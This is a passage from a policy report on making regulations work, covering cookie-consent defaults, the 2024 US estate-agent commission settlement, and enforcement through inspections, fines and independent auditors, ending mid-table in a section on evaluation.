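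A drafter can do something about each condition, but the firm's access to the customer is usually the easiest to restrict. The rule can require the service to work normally for anyone who has not answered, so that silence counts as refusal. It can also let the firm ask only once, and let people reopen the question whenever they like. Requiring equal effort for both answers is worth doing too, but firms can design a banner in so many ways that there is a lot of room to argue about what counts as equal. Requiring every firm to use the same question, tested in advance on ordinary people, leaves less room for argument.

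The default also has to be built into the website's code. A website that loads trackers first and switches them off later will sometimes fail to switch them off, whatever its owner intends. If the code loads no tracker until it has a record of consent, a developer's mistake will cause lost advertising revenue instead of unlawful tracking, and the owner will notice and have it fixed.

Evaluators should measure how much of the practice still occurs, not just how many people chose it. For overdrafts that means total fees charged, and for cookies it means the number of people tracked after refusing or not answering. If a firm can contact its customers as often as it likes, earns a lot from changing their minds, and alone controls how the question appears, the drafter should expect the firm to move customers off the default and consider limiting the practice instead.

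## Giving people an alternative, as in the home-sale commission settlements

Disclosures and defaults help people more when they have an alternative, so a drafter may also try to provide one. In the United States, a 2024 settlement changed the rules on estate agents' pay. Its supporters expected buyers to start bargaining over fees and cheaper agents to win business. Most agents now use the contracts the settlement requires, but their commissions are about the same as before.

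### How agents were paid

In a typical American home sale, one agent works for the seller and another for the buyer. The seller's agent lists the home on a multiple listing service, a regional database that agents share. Until August 2024, the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' main trade association, required each listing to include an offer of payment to the agent who brought the buyer. NAR did not set the amount. Sellers commonly paid a total of 5% to 6% of the sale price, which the two agents split about equally.

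Buyers therefore chose an agent without seeing a bill, although they probably paid part of the cost through a higher house price. *Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve research note (Banerjee and Paciorek, 2025), cites surveys in which almost half of buyers and sellers did not know how much their agent had been paid, and over a third did not know they could negotiate.

Home sellers in Missouri sued, arguing that the rule kept commissions high, and in October 2023 a federal jury awarded them $1.8 billion. NAR settled in March 2024 for $418 million and agreed to new rules, which took effect on 17 August. Agents may no longer advertise a payment to the buyer's agent on the listing service. Before an agent shows them a home, buyers must sign an agreement stating what the agent will earn. Sellers may still pay the buyer's agent, but they must make the offer elsewhere, such as by telephone.

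President Joe Biden said the settlement could save buyers and sellers as much as $10,000 on a sale, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers put the eventual saving at $100 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Several objectors, mostly lawyers with similar lawsuits, tried to overturn the agreement. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge on 19 August 2026, as Williams (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*. They could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the new rules will probably stay.

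### What happened to commissions

Redfin, an online estate agency that also publishes housing data, reports the average commission of buyers' agents each quarter. The last column shows the commission on a $400,000 home at each rate.

| Homes sold in | Average commission | On a $400,000 home |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 (settlement announced) | 2.43% | $9,720 |
| April–June 2024 | 2.38% | $9,520 |
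| July–September 2024 (new rules begin) | 2.36% | $9,440 |
| April–June 2025 | 2.43% | $9,720 |
| July–September 2025 | 2.42% | $9,680 |

The fall was worth at most $280 on such a home, and most of it came before the rules took effect. Redfin's *Buyer’s Agent Commissions Tick Up to Pre-NAR Settlement Levels* attributes the fall partly to publicity, from which sellers learned that they could negotiate. The saving had disappeared a year later. In the latest figures, from Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly* (2025), the commission rate was highest for homes under $500,000, at 2.52%, and lowest for those over $1 million, at 2.22%.

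The averages come from a few thousand sales each quarter that Redfin had some part in, so they are not a random sample of the country's sales. Redfin leaves out most sales in which its own agents represented the buyer, because it charges less than its competitors and wants to track the rest of the industry. As a result, the figures would leave out buyers who switched to Redfin for its lower fees.

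A survey of estate agents by RISMedia, a trade news publisher, did find a substantial fall. The average total commission dropped from 5.64% to 4.96% in the months after the change, according to Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement* (2025). By the following summer it had risen again by 0.37 points, according to Tepping's *Commissions Still (Slightly) Down One Year Post-Settlement* (2025). That left it about 0.3 points below where it started, which is within the survey's normal year-to-year variation.

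Agents' accounts of their pay are weak evidence, and the first round covered only the weeks just after the change. The Real Deal's *What happened to the post-NAR commission armageddon?* (2025) quotes industry analyst Mike DelPrete, who flatly rejected the survey's finding that the income gap between experienced and inexperienced agents had widened. The second round, with 623 respondents, fits the Redfin data better. According to RISMedia, 78% of agents in that round said the seller always paid the buyer's agent, up from 71% just after the change but below the 86% before it.

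Jefferson Duarte and David Zhang, economists at Rice University, designed a stronger test. In *The Economic Effects of the 2024 NAR Settlement* (2024), a plan registered with the American Economic Association, they proposed to survey 2,000 agents before the change and 3,000 after it, enough to detect a shift in rates of about 0.05 percentage points. As a comparison group, they used states that already required written buyer agreements. They found little change in commissions and almost no growth in discount agencies, according to Burdick (2025), in *More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents*.

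The number of buyers without an agent rose by about 1.7% nationally (presumably percentage points) and by 1.9% in states where the agreements were new. Experienced agents also took a little business from inexperienced ones. Both changes suggest that a few customers had begun to think about what an agent was worth to them, but more than 90% of buyers still used one.

The comparison between states mostly isolates the effect of the written agreements, because agents in nearly all states lost the right to advertise payments at the same time. To estimate the effect of that ban, Duarte and Zhang had to compare the same market before and after it, in a period when home sales were slow for other reasons.

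### What buyers' advisers saw

For *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings*, Cornelissen, McCann and Weiland (2026) surveyed 223 housing counsellors in 37 states in July and August 2025. These counsellors advise first-time buyers and earn nothing from the sale, so they have less reason than agents to describe the market favourably. Only 7% agreed that their clients were paying smaller commissions than a year earlier, while 36% disagreed. Two-thirds said their clients negotiated fees only sometimes or less often.

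The counsellors disagree with the agents about who pays. Only 26% said that sellers often or always paid the buyer's agent. The two groups may be describing different customers, since counsellors work mostly with people who have little money to bargain with. If so, the settlement has shifted part of the commission to first-time buyers without reducing it. This has rarely stopped them from buying, though. Only 9% of counsellors said that purchases often or always fell through because the buyer could not afford the commission and the seller would not help.

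Researchers from the Consumer Policy Center, a consumer group, posed as buyers and asked agents for their rates. Of the 269 who answered, 95% quoted between 2.5% and 3%, and nearly three times as many quoted 3% as 2.5%, according to RISMedia. BAM's *New Study Calls Out Price-Fixing Patterns Among Buyer Agents Post-Settlement* reports that some told the callers they could see homes without signing a contract, so some agents were not even formally following the new rules.

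The newest data come from a survey of readers by The Close, a website for estate agents. *Nearly Two Years After the NAR Settlement, Compensation Hasn't Changed Much* (Doyle, 2026), published in July 2026, reported that 78% of respondents put the usual pay of a buyer's agent at 2.5% or more, and that 73% said the seller paid it in most sales. Doyle does not give the number of respondents, and newsletter readers are not a random sample, but the answers do not suggest that fees eventually fell. In December 2026, *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* (Ostrowski, 2026) explained to buyers why the savings had still not arrived.

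### Fifteen states had already tried half of it

Part of this result was predictable. Between 1993 and 2016, at least 15 states began requiring written agreements between buyers and their agents. Banerjee and Paciorek compared the commissions that sellers advertised in those states before and after the change. They used about 45 million listings from 1995 to 2023 and adjusted for national trends and house prices.

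The agreements lowered commissions by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.047, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.12 points to a rise of 0.06. Even a 0.12-point fall would save less than $500 on a $400,000 home. The laws may have had a small benefit that the data were too noisy to detect, but nothing close to what people expected of the settlement.

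The wording of the agreements helps to explain this. Oklahoma's standard form lets the buyer tick a box agreeing that the buyer's agent will be paid whatever the seller's agent offers, so both parties can sign without discussing a figure. The settlement is stricter, because it requires the agreement to specify the pay and bars the agent from collecting more.

Agents and their lawyers still write the forms. Tanya Monestier, a law professor who objected to the settlement in court, reviewed the new contracts and found a clause that seemed to let agents collect more than the agreed fee. Some agents also amend the agreement after the buyer has signed it, which critics call a workaround. If a buyer agreed to 2.5% and the agent learns that the seller will pay 3%, the agent can ask the buyer to sign a new version at 3%.

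The state laws tested only half of the settlement, the written agreements. Sellers in those states could still advertise a commission on the listing service, and nobody had tested a ban on that for as long or in as many places. The Federal Reserve note appeared nine months after the new rules began, but the state laws and the listings data already existed in 2024. With a few months' work, the parties would have found that written agreements alone were unlikely to achieve much.

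### Why the usual rate holds

For decades, sellers had good reason to fear offering buyers' agents a lower commission than their neighbours did. Every listing showed the commission, so an agent could steer clients away from homes with low commissions without the clients knowing. Earlier research that Banerjee and Paciorek review found that these homes took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all. Agencies that charged less also got less cooperation from larger firms.

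A study of 265,000 listings in 30 markets, from June 2021 to February 2022, found the same pattern. John Hatfield of the University of Texas and two colleagues compared the commission offered on each home with the going rate in its market. Homes with offers below the going rate sold more slowly or not at all, according to McCombs School of Business' *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*. One of the researchers had worked for REX, a discount agency that had an interest in the result. Sellers who offer low commissions may also be stubborn about price, which would slow their sales even if agents didn't steer buyers away.

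The risk of steering can keep sellers offering the usual commission. Suppose the owner of a $400,000 home could save $4,000 by offering the buyer's agent 2% instead of 3%. If the lower offer adds a 50% chance of waiting another four months, and each month costs $2,500 in mortgage payments, tax and upkeep, the expected loss is $5,000. The owner therefore offers 3%, as does every seller who makes the same calculation, although they would all be better off if they cut their offers together.

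The settlement was supposed to end this by hiding the offers from buyers' agents. But an agent can find out what a seller is paying with a phone call, as Chris Kelly, head of the large agency HomeServices of America, pointed out in a panel discussion reported by Tepping. Journalists have also described agents sharing offers by email, text message and coded signals during viewings, such as playing a particular film on the television. Some of these stories may be exaggerated, and Kelly dismissed one in which the signal was a plate of cookies.

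The written agreement can even give buyers a reason to avoid sellers who offer a lower commission, so agents no longer have to steer them away. If a buyer has promised an agent 3% of a $400,000 home, or $12,000, and the seller will pay only $8,000, the buyer has to pay the other $4,000.

A shortage of cash makes this worse, because a buyer who pays an agent directly usually needs the money at closing. If the seller pays the agent instead and adds $10,000 to the price, a buyer putting 5% down needs only $500 more in cash and borrows the rest. Borrowing costs more over the life of the mortgage, but many first-time buyers have no choice.

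The housing market has also favoured buyers. In June 2025 it had over 500,000 more sellers than buyers, the widest gap since Redfin's records began in 2013. Buyers could have used this advantage to push down the price of the home, and some did, but they also used it to make sellers pay their agents. A Redfin agent in Austin, Texas, said that most buyers' agents there were asking for 3%, up from 2.5% to 2.75% before the settlement. The pressure on sellers continued into 2026, when more of them were offering concessions to close a sale, according to Larsen (2026), in *Are the Scales Tipping Toward Buyers?*

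Another explanation is that the rates were fair to begin with. An essay on Econlib, an economics website, argues that buyers and sellers freely agreed on a price for a valuable service, and that the plaintiffs mistook this for market power. It also objects that the settlement removed useful price information from the listing service. The second point is a good one, because the settlement was meant to encourage people to compare prices, and hiding them makes that harder.

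The first is harder to accept, because if customers were paying for value, a skilled agent should earn a higher rate than a beginner. RISMedia's survey found a negligible difference in rates between agents with more than ten years' experience and those with less. RISMedia also reports that 64% of agents still gave an average rate of exactly 2.5% or 3%. One counsellor in Oregon told Cornelissen and colleagues that buyers who haggled could get a reputation as difficult and struggle to find an agent, though this is only one person's account.

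### Whether the change needs more years

People who expected the settlement to work can reasonably say that two years is too short to judge it. Banerjee and Paciorek wrote that its effects would probably play out over years. Stephen Brobeck of the Consumer Policy Center told Axios that consumer groups had expected change to come very slowly, because some agents would try to preserve the old system. Most people buy a home only a few times in their lives, so buyers learn slowly from experience.

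Commissions change slowly. The average rate that sellers advertised to buyers' agents fell from about 3% in the late 1990s to about 2.7% in the early 2020s, even though websites such as Zillow had let buyers search for homes on their own. Rising house prices account for more than half of that fall, since an agent can accept a lower percentage of a larger sum. At that pace, an evaluator would need many years of data to notice if the decline sped up.

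However, the pattern so far does not look like slow adoption, in which a few people change first and others follow. Commissions dipped around the time of the announcement and then went back up. Flat fees and "menus" of separately priced services did not become more common in the first year, according to Tepping. The best sign of gradual change is a small rise in buyers without agents.

A Redfin agent in Chicago expects more sellers to offer low commissions once homes start selling quickly again. If demand recovers but commissions stay near 2.4%, lack of time will be a poor explanation for the settlement's results.

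### Stockbrokers after May 1975

American stockbrokers went through a similar reform half a century earlier, and some of their prices fell fast. Members of the New York Stock Exchange had charged fixed minimum commissions since the 18th century. For a long time the charge rose almost in proportion to the number of shares, so a pension fund buying 10,000 shares paid far more than its order cost to handle. Brokers could not compete for such customers on price, so they offered free research and other favours.

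On 1 May 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, abolished fixed commission rates on stock trades. Large institutions began bargaining at once, and within a few years they were paying roughly half as much per share. Discount brokers such as Charles Schwab and Quick & Reilly also appeared, carrying out orders cheaply for individuals who did not want advice.

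Commissions hardly fell for small investors who stayed with traditional brokers, and some firms raised their charges on the smallest orders, which the fixed rates had kept artificially cheap. Small investors had to move to a discount broker to save money, and most didn't for years. Discounters still had only a small share of the retail business at the end of the 1970s.

Unlike home buyers, the institutions traded every day, knew what they were paying and could take a large amount of business elsewhere. The reform also removed a binding minimum price, whereas estate agents had always been free to charge less and had mostly chosen not to.

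The discount stockbrokers also had an advantage. Somebody selling shares on an exchange doesn't know or care what commission the buyer is paying, so traditional brokers had no easy way to punish a discounter's customers. A seller who hires a discount estate agent still depends on other agents to bring buyers, and the settlement didn't change that.

Home buyers are more like the small investors of 1975 than the institutions. Those investors' experience suggests that a cheaper option can take a decade or more to spread, which is a reason to wait before judging the settlements. But the cheaper brokers were already winning customers in the first few years, while Duarte and Zhang found that discount estate agencies had gained almost none.

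### Designing an alternative that people can use

An alternative is useful only if the person who chooses it keeps the saving. Michigan Public's *Homebuyers and sellers say agents' cuts are too big* (2025) describes Jim Xiao, who paid an agent a flat $10,000 to help him buy a home in Georgia. That is the same as a 2.5% commission on a $400,000 home and $10,000 less than one on an $800,000 home. But if the seller has already offered to pay the buyer's agent 2.5%, a buyer who finds a cheaper agent gains only if he gets the difference back through a lower price or a rebate.

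Some states have made this harder by banning agents from giving buyers a rebate out of their commission. Banerjee and Paciorek found eight such states. The bans had no detectable effect on advertised rates, but the data do not include rebates, so the study could not measure what buyers in those states lost.

A rule could let sellers offer money to the buyer but not to the buyer's agent. A buyer with a $10,000 credit who hired an agent for $4,000 would keep $6,000, and so would have a reason to ask what the agent charged. The buyer would still not need extra cash at closing. Mortgage lenders limit how buyers can use credits from a seller, so their rules would have to change too.

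A stricter rule would require buyers and sellers to pay their own agents. The economist Gi Heung Kim, whose work RISMedia (2025) describes, modelled a market in which they do so and found that commissions fell by at least half. The settlement has not tested this prediction, because most sellers still pay both agents. The stricter rule would also hurt buyers with little cash, the group critics of the settlement worried about most.

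Lower commissions may not help first-time buyers much. In the model in *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2024), lower selling costs make homes more valuable to own, so house prices rise and most of the benefit goes to existing homeowners. A drafter who wants to help first-time buyers should therefore measure the total they pay, including the price of the home.

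People also need to be able to find the alternative. The settlement removed commission offers from the listing service without replacing them with other price information, and researchers lost their main source of data. Cornelissen and colleagues want the federal housing finance regulator to collect and publish the fees that agents actually receive. Publishing fees could help agents match one another's prices, as it did with Airbnb's hosts, but agents, unlike buyers, already know the going rate.

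Buyers without an agent need access to the same homes as everyone else. Some agencies now market homes privately to selected agents or buyers before or instead of listing them. In the counsellors' survey, 46% said first-time buyers struggled with these "pocket listings" at least sometimes. NAR has relaxed its rule against the practice. If private marketing spreads, buyers will again need a well-connected agent to find a home, whatever the agent charges.

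Before relying on an alternative, a drafter should find out how many people already use it and what stops the rest. Nearly 9% of agents in RISMedia's 2025 survey had at some point worked for a flat fee or from a menu of services, so the option existed before anyone tried to encourage it. The main obstacles were that sellers feared losing buyers and buyers gained nothing by choosing a cheaper agent. Banning the advertising of commissions in one database did not remove either obstacle.

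## Enforcing the rule through inspections, penalties and independent auditors

A firm that expects nobody to check can carry on as before, however well the drafter chooses the scope, the duty and the default. Enforcement works by raising the expected penalty. Legislators often do this by increasing the maximum fine, because that costs little to enact. Raising the chance of punishment takes inspectors and money, but evidence from the cases with good data suggests that it usually achieves more.

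### Testing 1,000 websites in Britain

In January 2025 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out to bring the country's 1,000 most popular websites into compliance with cookie law. ICO (2025) reported that it had already tested the top 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them.

The ICO tested each site for three faults: storing advertising cookies before the visitor made a choice, making refusal harder than acceptance, and storing advertising cookies after the visitor refused. A site that failed received a letter listing its shortcomings. If it did not improve, the ICO opened an investigation, and in 17 cases it issued a preliminary enforcement notice. In such a notice, the regulator states what it intends to order, and the company can respond before the order becomes binding.

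By December 2025, 415 sites had passed without any contact from the ICO, 564 had failed at first but passed after it intervened, and 21 were still failing. At least 547 of the 564 changed without a preliminary notice. By April 2026, 992 sites were passing, according to the ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2026). *Time to spring clean your digital marketing*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the campaign achieved this without fines.

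The ICO also approached the consent management platforms that supply banners to nearly 80% of the top 500 websites. OneTrust and Usercentrics, two of the largest, produced templates for Britain that follow the regulator's guidance, and Sourcepoint and Inmobi improved their existing ones. Website owners still have to adopt the new templates.

These results deserve a little discounting because the ICO designed and ran the test and was reporting on the success of its own campaign. The test checked only advertising cookies, so a site could pass while measuring its visitors' behaviour without consent. Each result describes one site on one day, and the ICO plans further tests because it worries that sites will go back to their old practices.

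Another test gave a much worse result. ALT Agency, a web design firm in Birmingham, checked 200 household-name websites in 2026, and 120 set tracking cookies before the visitor had answered the banner, according to Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations*. The firm counted analytics cookies as well as advertising ones and gave no separate figure for advertising, so both results could be correct. It may also gain business from finding faults. But its test suggests that website owners fixed what the regulator was checking and left other tracking in place.

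The campaign had no comparison group either, and some sites would have improved anyway. But the share passing rose from about 42% to 98% within a year, whereas reject buttons had spread slowly over the previous six years. Some of the 415 sites may have complied because they had heard about the campaign, in which case the ICO's figures understate its effect.

### Why scattered fines seemed to do nothing

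In the scan of 31 countries by Nouwens and colleagues, compliance was not detectably higher in countries that had fined companies over cookies. An individual website's chance of being punished reconciles this finding with the British result.

Suppose 100,000 websites in a country have unlawful banners, and the regulator fines five of them a year. Each site has a one in 20,000 chance of being fined, so even a €1 million fine has an expected cost of €50 a year. Suppose the regulator instead tests 1,000 named sites, writes to those that fail, and fines one in five of those that ignore the letter. Ignoring the letter then has an expected cost of €20,000, even if the fine is only €100,000.

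The letter also helps website owners correct mistakes they do not know about, such as mislabelled trackers, because it lists the faults on their own site. Reading about a fine against another company will not help them find these mistakes.

The threat of a fine probably still mattered, since a website has less reason to answer a regulator that it knows will never fine it. Britain has also raised the maximum penalty for cookie breaches, bringing it closer to the level for other data protection offences, according to Mondaq's *ICO cookie crackdown 2.0*. The campaign therefore shows that a regulator with the power to fine may rarely need to use it if it tests identifiable firms repeatedly.

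However, this approach covers few firms. The ICO estimates that its 1,000 sites reach about 80% of British internet users over 14, so the effort was worthwhile, but smaller websites are about as likely to face enforcement as before.

### Random safety inspections in the United States

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace after a serious accident. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects, so a simple comparison will overstate how much inspections help.

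Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms selected this way with 409 uninspected firms, each matched to a selected firm by industry, region and, as closely as possible, number of employees.

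The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that safety law requires firms to keep, because inspectors often order firms to keep better logs, which makes injuries appear to rise. After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower. There was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

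Inspected firms were no more likely to close. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that employment was 2.7% higher after an inspection, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%. The estimate for sales was close to zero but much less precise, so a fall of up to 8% remains plausible.

The agency chose the firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew them from, so they had to find the comparison firms themselves. A US Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence as moderate. The sample also included only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

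The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose dangerous workplaces for inspection by lottery, and this time they knew which workplaces had not been chosen. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the trial covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over about four years, the workplaces chosen had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, there would be a 7% probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance.

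The true effect may be somewhat larger, because inspectors did not visit about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and did visit about a quarter of those not chosen within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. Each inspection prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries and cost the regulator about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury avoided. That is good value even if the 9.4% estimate from California was too high. Neither study could measure how many firms improved because they feared a visit, so both may understate the benefit of having inspectors.

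### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

A regulator with too few inspectors can require firms to hire private auditors, but an auditor who depends on the firm for income has a reason to please it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of this conflict of interest and tested a remedy.

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit an audit every year. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times and measures the pollution in the factory's air and water. Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, which was less than the measurements cost at most factories, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

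Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. In the reformed group:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund.
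- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The table shows the share of airborne dust readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

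| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

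Factories in the reformed group polluted less in response, and six months after the last audit visit their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and trimming their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

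Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories had cleaned up, but not always enough to comply, and those slightly over the limit had done little. The regulator's approach to punishment explains this, because an honest audit made severe punishment much more likely only for the worst polluters. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

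Accurate audits therefore help only when someone acts on them. New York City's law on hiring software sets no penalty for a bad audit result, and it leaves employers to choose and pay the auditor.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, repeat readings alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, and a higher fee alone would be extra profit. They tentatively estimate the total cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300. Over a longer period, auditors and the engineers who check them might begin to collude.

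### A larger fine for American hospitals

Since January 2021, American hospitals have had to publish their prices, including the rates they negotiate with insurers, in a file that computers can read. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, enforces the rule. The maximum fine was $300 a day at first. In January 2022 CMS raised it to $10 per bed per day, with a daily minimum of $300 and a daily maximum of $5,500, so a large hospital could owe about $2 million a year.

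Kong and Ji (2023), in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, checked the websites of 4,377 hospitals in December 2021 and again a year later. The share that had posted negotiated prices rose from 70.4% to 87.7%. The new fine increased with hospital size only between 30 and 550 beds, and compliance rose with size only in that range. If larger hospitals had improved faster simply because they had better computer systems, compliance should have risen with size outside that range too.

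The effect was real but small. An extra $500,000 a year in potential fines was associated with a rise of 2.9 percentage points in compliance, and the higher fines explained only 13% of the overall improvement. Kong and Ji estimate that it would take a further $1.4 million per hospital to get compliance above 95%. CMS had fined only two hospitals by then, so most others probably thought a fine unlikely. A second study, *Trends in hospital price transparency after implementation of the CMS Final Rule*, estimates that 20% more hospitals disclosed prices after the change than the earlier trend predicted. But it did not compare them with hospitals whose potential fine stayed the same, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

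Nobody agrees on how many hospitals comply, because each count uses a different definition.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Ji | December 2022 | Any negotiated prices posted | 88% |
| CMS | 2022 | Both parts of the rule met | 70% |
| Federal inspector general | 2023 | Required hospitals in compliance | 54% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | Early 2023 | Full compliance | 25% |
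| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | 2024 | Full compliance | 21% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | September 2026 | Full compliance | 49% |

The American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals, cites the CMS figure to rebut PatientRightsAdvocate.org, a group that campaigns for price transparency (AHA, 2023). The inspector general blamed low compliance partly on CMS having too few staff to check, according to Advisory Board (2026).

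The newest figures come from the campaign group's review of 2,000 hospitals, *Majority of Hospitals Still Noncompliant with Hospital Price Transparency Rule* (2026). It attributes the jump in compliance from 21% to 49% largely to clearer technical instructions from CMS, and also mentions CMS's warning letters. Forvis Mazars' *Price transparency enforcement* (2026) reports that CMS warned 519 hospitals between April and early June.

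Far fewer hospitals publish prices that a patient could use. Only 18% gave dollar prices for at least half of their services, and many of the rest posted percentages or formulas that nobody could turn into a price without more information. Hospital Management reported that the figure in the group's previous report was 16.8%. If the group used the same measure both times, the share of hospitals in full compliance rose by 28 points while the share with usable prices rose by about one. Kong and Ji had already described hospitals that "quasi-comply" by posting prices where few people will find them, which satisfies an inspector who looks only for a file.

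The letters may still lead to more fines. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Hundreds of hospitals warned over price transparency failings, AP reports*, a warned hospital normally has 90 days to correct its faults and then 45 days to submit a plan. A hospital warned in April would therefore not face a fine before mid-August. CMS had fined 28 hospitals in all by September. Hughes (2026) reports in *FTC escalates price transparency crackdown with warning letters to hospitals* that in October the Federal Trade Commission warned two dozen hospital systems that incomplete or misleading prices could also break consumer protection law.

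Compliance can also lapse. Between the group's two reports in 2024, 449 hospitals, about two-thirds of those that had passed in February, went from compliant to noncompliant, according to *Just 21% of U.S. hospitals complying with federal price transparency rule*. CMS had introduced a stricter file format in the meantime, so many of them may have failed to meet the new requirement rather than removed their prices. In either case, a regulator that tested them only once would have missed the change.

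### Choosing how to enforce

The main options cost regulators and firms very different amounts.

| Option | Cost to the regulator | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or random checks | High if inspectors must visit, low if software can test a website | Staff time, plus whatever needs fixing |
| Waiting for complaints | Low | None until somebody complains |
| Fine per violation or per day | Low, because the sum is simple | Often trivial for a large firm and heavy for a small one |
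| Fine based on revenue | Higher, since large sums invite appeals | In proportion to size |
| Auditor hired by the firm | Very low | Low, as firms can shop for a cheap audit |
| Auditor assigned by the regulator | Running the fund and repeating some tests | A realistic fee, nearly twice the old price in Gujarat |
| Private lawsuits | Almost none | Legal fees and possibly very large damages |

Complaints are useful when the person harmed can recognise the breach, as a hotel guest can with a surprise charge, but they are a poor guide to hidden conduct, such as the use of hiring software in New York City. Where conduct is hidden, the rule should require the regulator to test a minimum number of firms each year. These should include the firms that affect the most people and a random sample, so that no firm can be sure of escaping a test. The regulator should announce that it will test again and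 vary what it tests.

A daily fine gives a firm a reason to fix the problem quickly. In 2023, CMS fined Holy Cross Hospital $4,230 a day for 77 days, a total of $325,710. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board decided the hospital's challenge in February 2026. A fine based on revenue would be much larger. The hospitals in Kong and Ji's study had average revenue of about $217 million, so a fine of 4%, the maximum under European data protection law, would be about $8.7 million, or 17 times their average potential annual penalty under the 2022 rules. But a regulator might never impose so large a fine on a hospital that patients depend on, and firms would then learn to disregard the threat.

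The better choice is usually a moderate fine that the regulator will actually impose, and that increases with the size of the firm and with each day the violation continues. The Gujarat results also support starting the fine at the legal limit. If serious punishment starts only at ten times the limit, firms have little reason to go below that.

When a rule requires an audit, the regulator should assign the auditor at random, set the fee and collect it from the firm. It should also repeat some of the tests and take work away from auditors whose results do not match its own. Auditors in a technical field may need months to learn how a firm works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Where only two or three auditors are qualified, random assignment will achieve less, and the regulator will have to rely more on repeat testing.

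Private lawsuits let people enforce a rule when the regulator will not. Since 2008, Illinois has let individuals sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation when their fingerprints or face scans are collected unlawfully, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case. But damages per violation can become excessive. In 2023 the state's highest court held that every scan was a separate violation, in a case where the restaurant chain White Castle estimated its possible liability at over $17 billion. Legislators changed the law the next year to limit each person to one award.

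Lawyers also choose cases for the money they might recover, and the parties may settle without changing the conduct. The estate agents' settlement, which came from a private lawsuit, left commissions about the same. A drafter who allows lawsuits should cap the damages for each person and require any settlement to state what conduct will change. The regulator should then have the power to test for that change, as it would after its own cases.

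## Measuring whether practice has changed

To judge a rule, an evaluator has to know what firms did before it and what they would have done without it. Both are much easier to find out if somebody plans for them before the rule takes effect. Suppose a new rule requires every care home to have a nurse on duty overnight. The evaluation has five steps:

1. Name the conduct. Here it is the share of nights with no nurse in the building, not the share of homes with a staffing policy.
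2. Record it before the rule, over several periods, starting before the announcement if possible. Payroll data are better than rotas written for the regulator.
3. Choose a comparison group, such as similar homes in a neighbouring region that has no such rule.
4. Publish in advance the result that will count as failure. For example, the rule fails if, after two years, the share of nights without a nurse has not fallen by at least five percentage points more than in the comparison homes.
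5. Have somebody other than the regulated firms do the measuring. In Gujarat, auditors whom the factories paid missed most of the breaches.

### Two estimates that disagree

Evaluators often skip the comparison group because it takes the most work. This table uses invented numbers for the share of nights without a nurse, under two different labour markets.

| | Homes under the rule | Comparison homes | Before-and-after estimate | Estimate with comparison group |
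|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses become easier to hire | 30% → 24% | 28% → 16% | 6 points better | 6 points worse |
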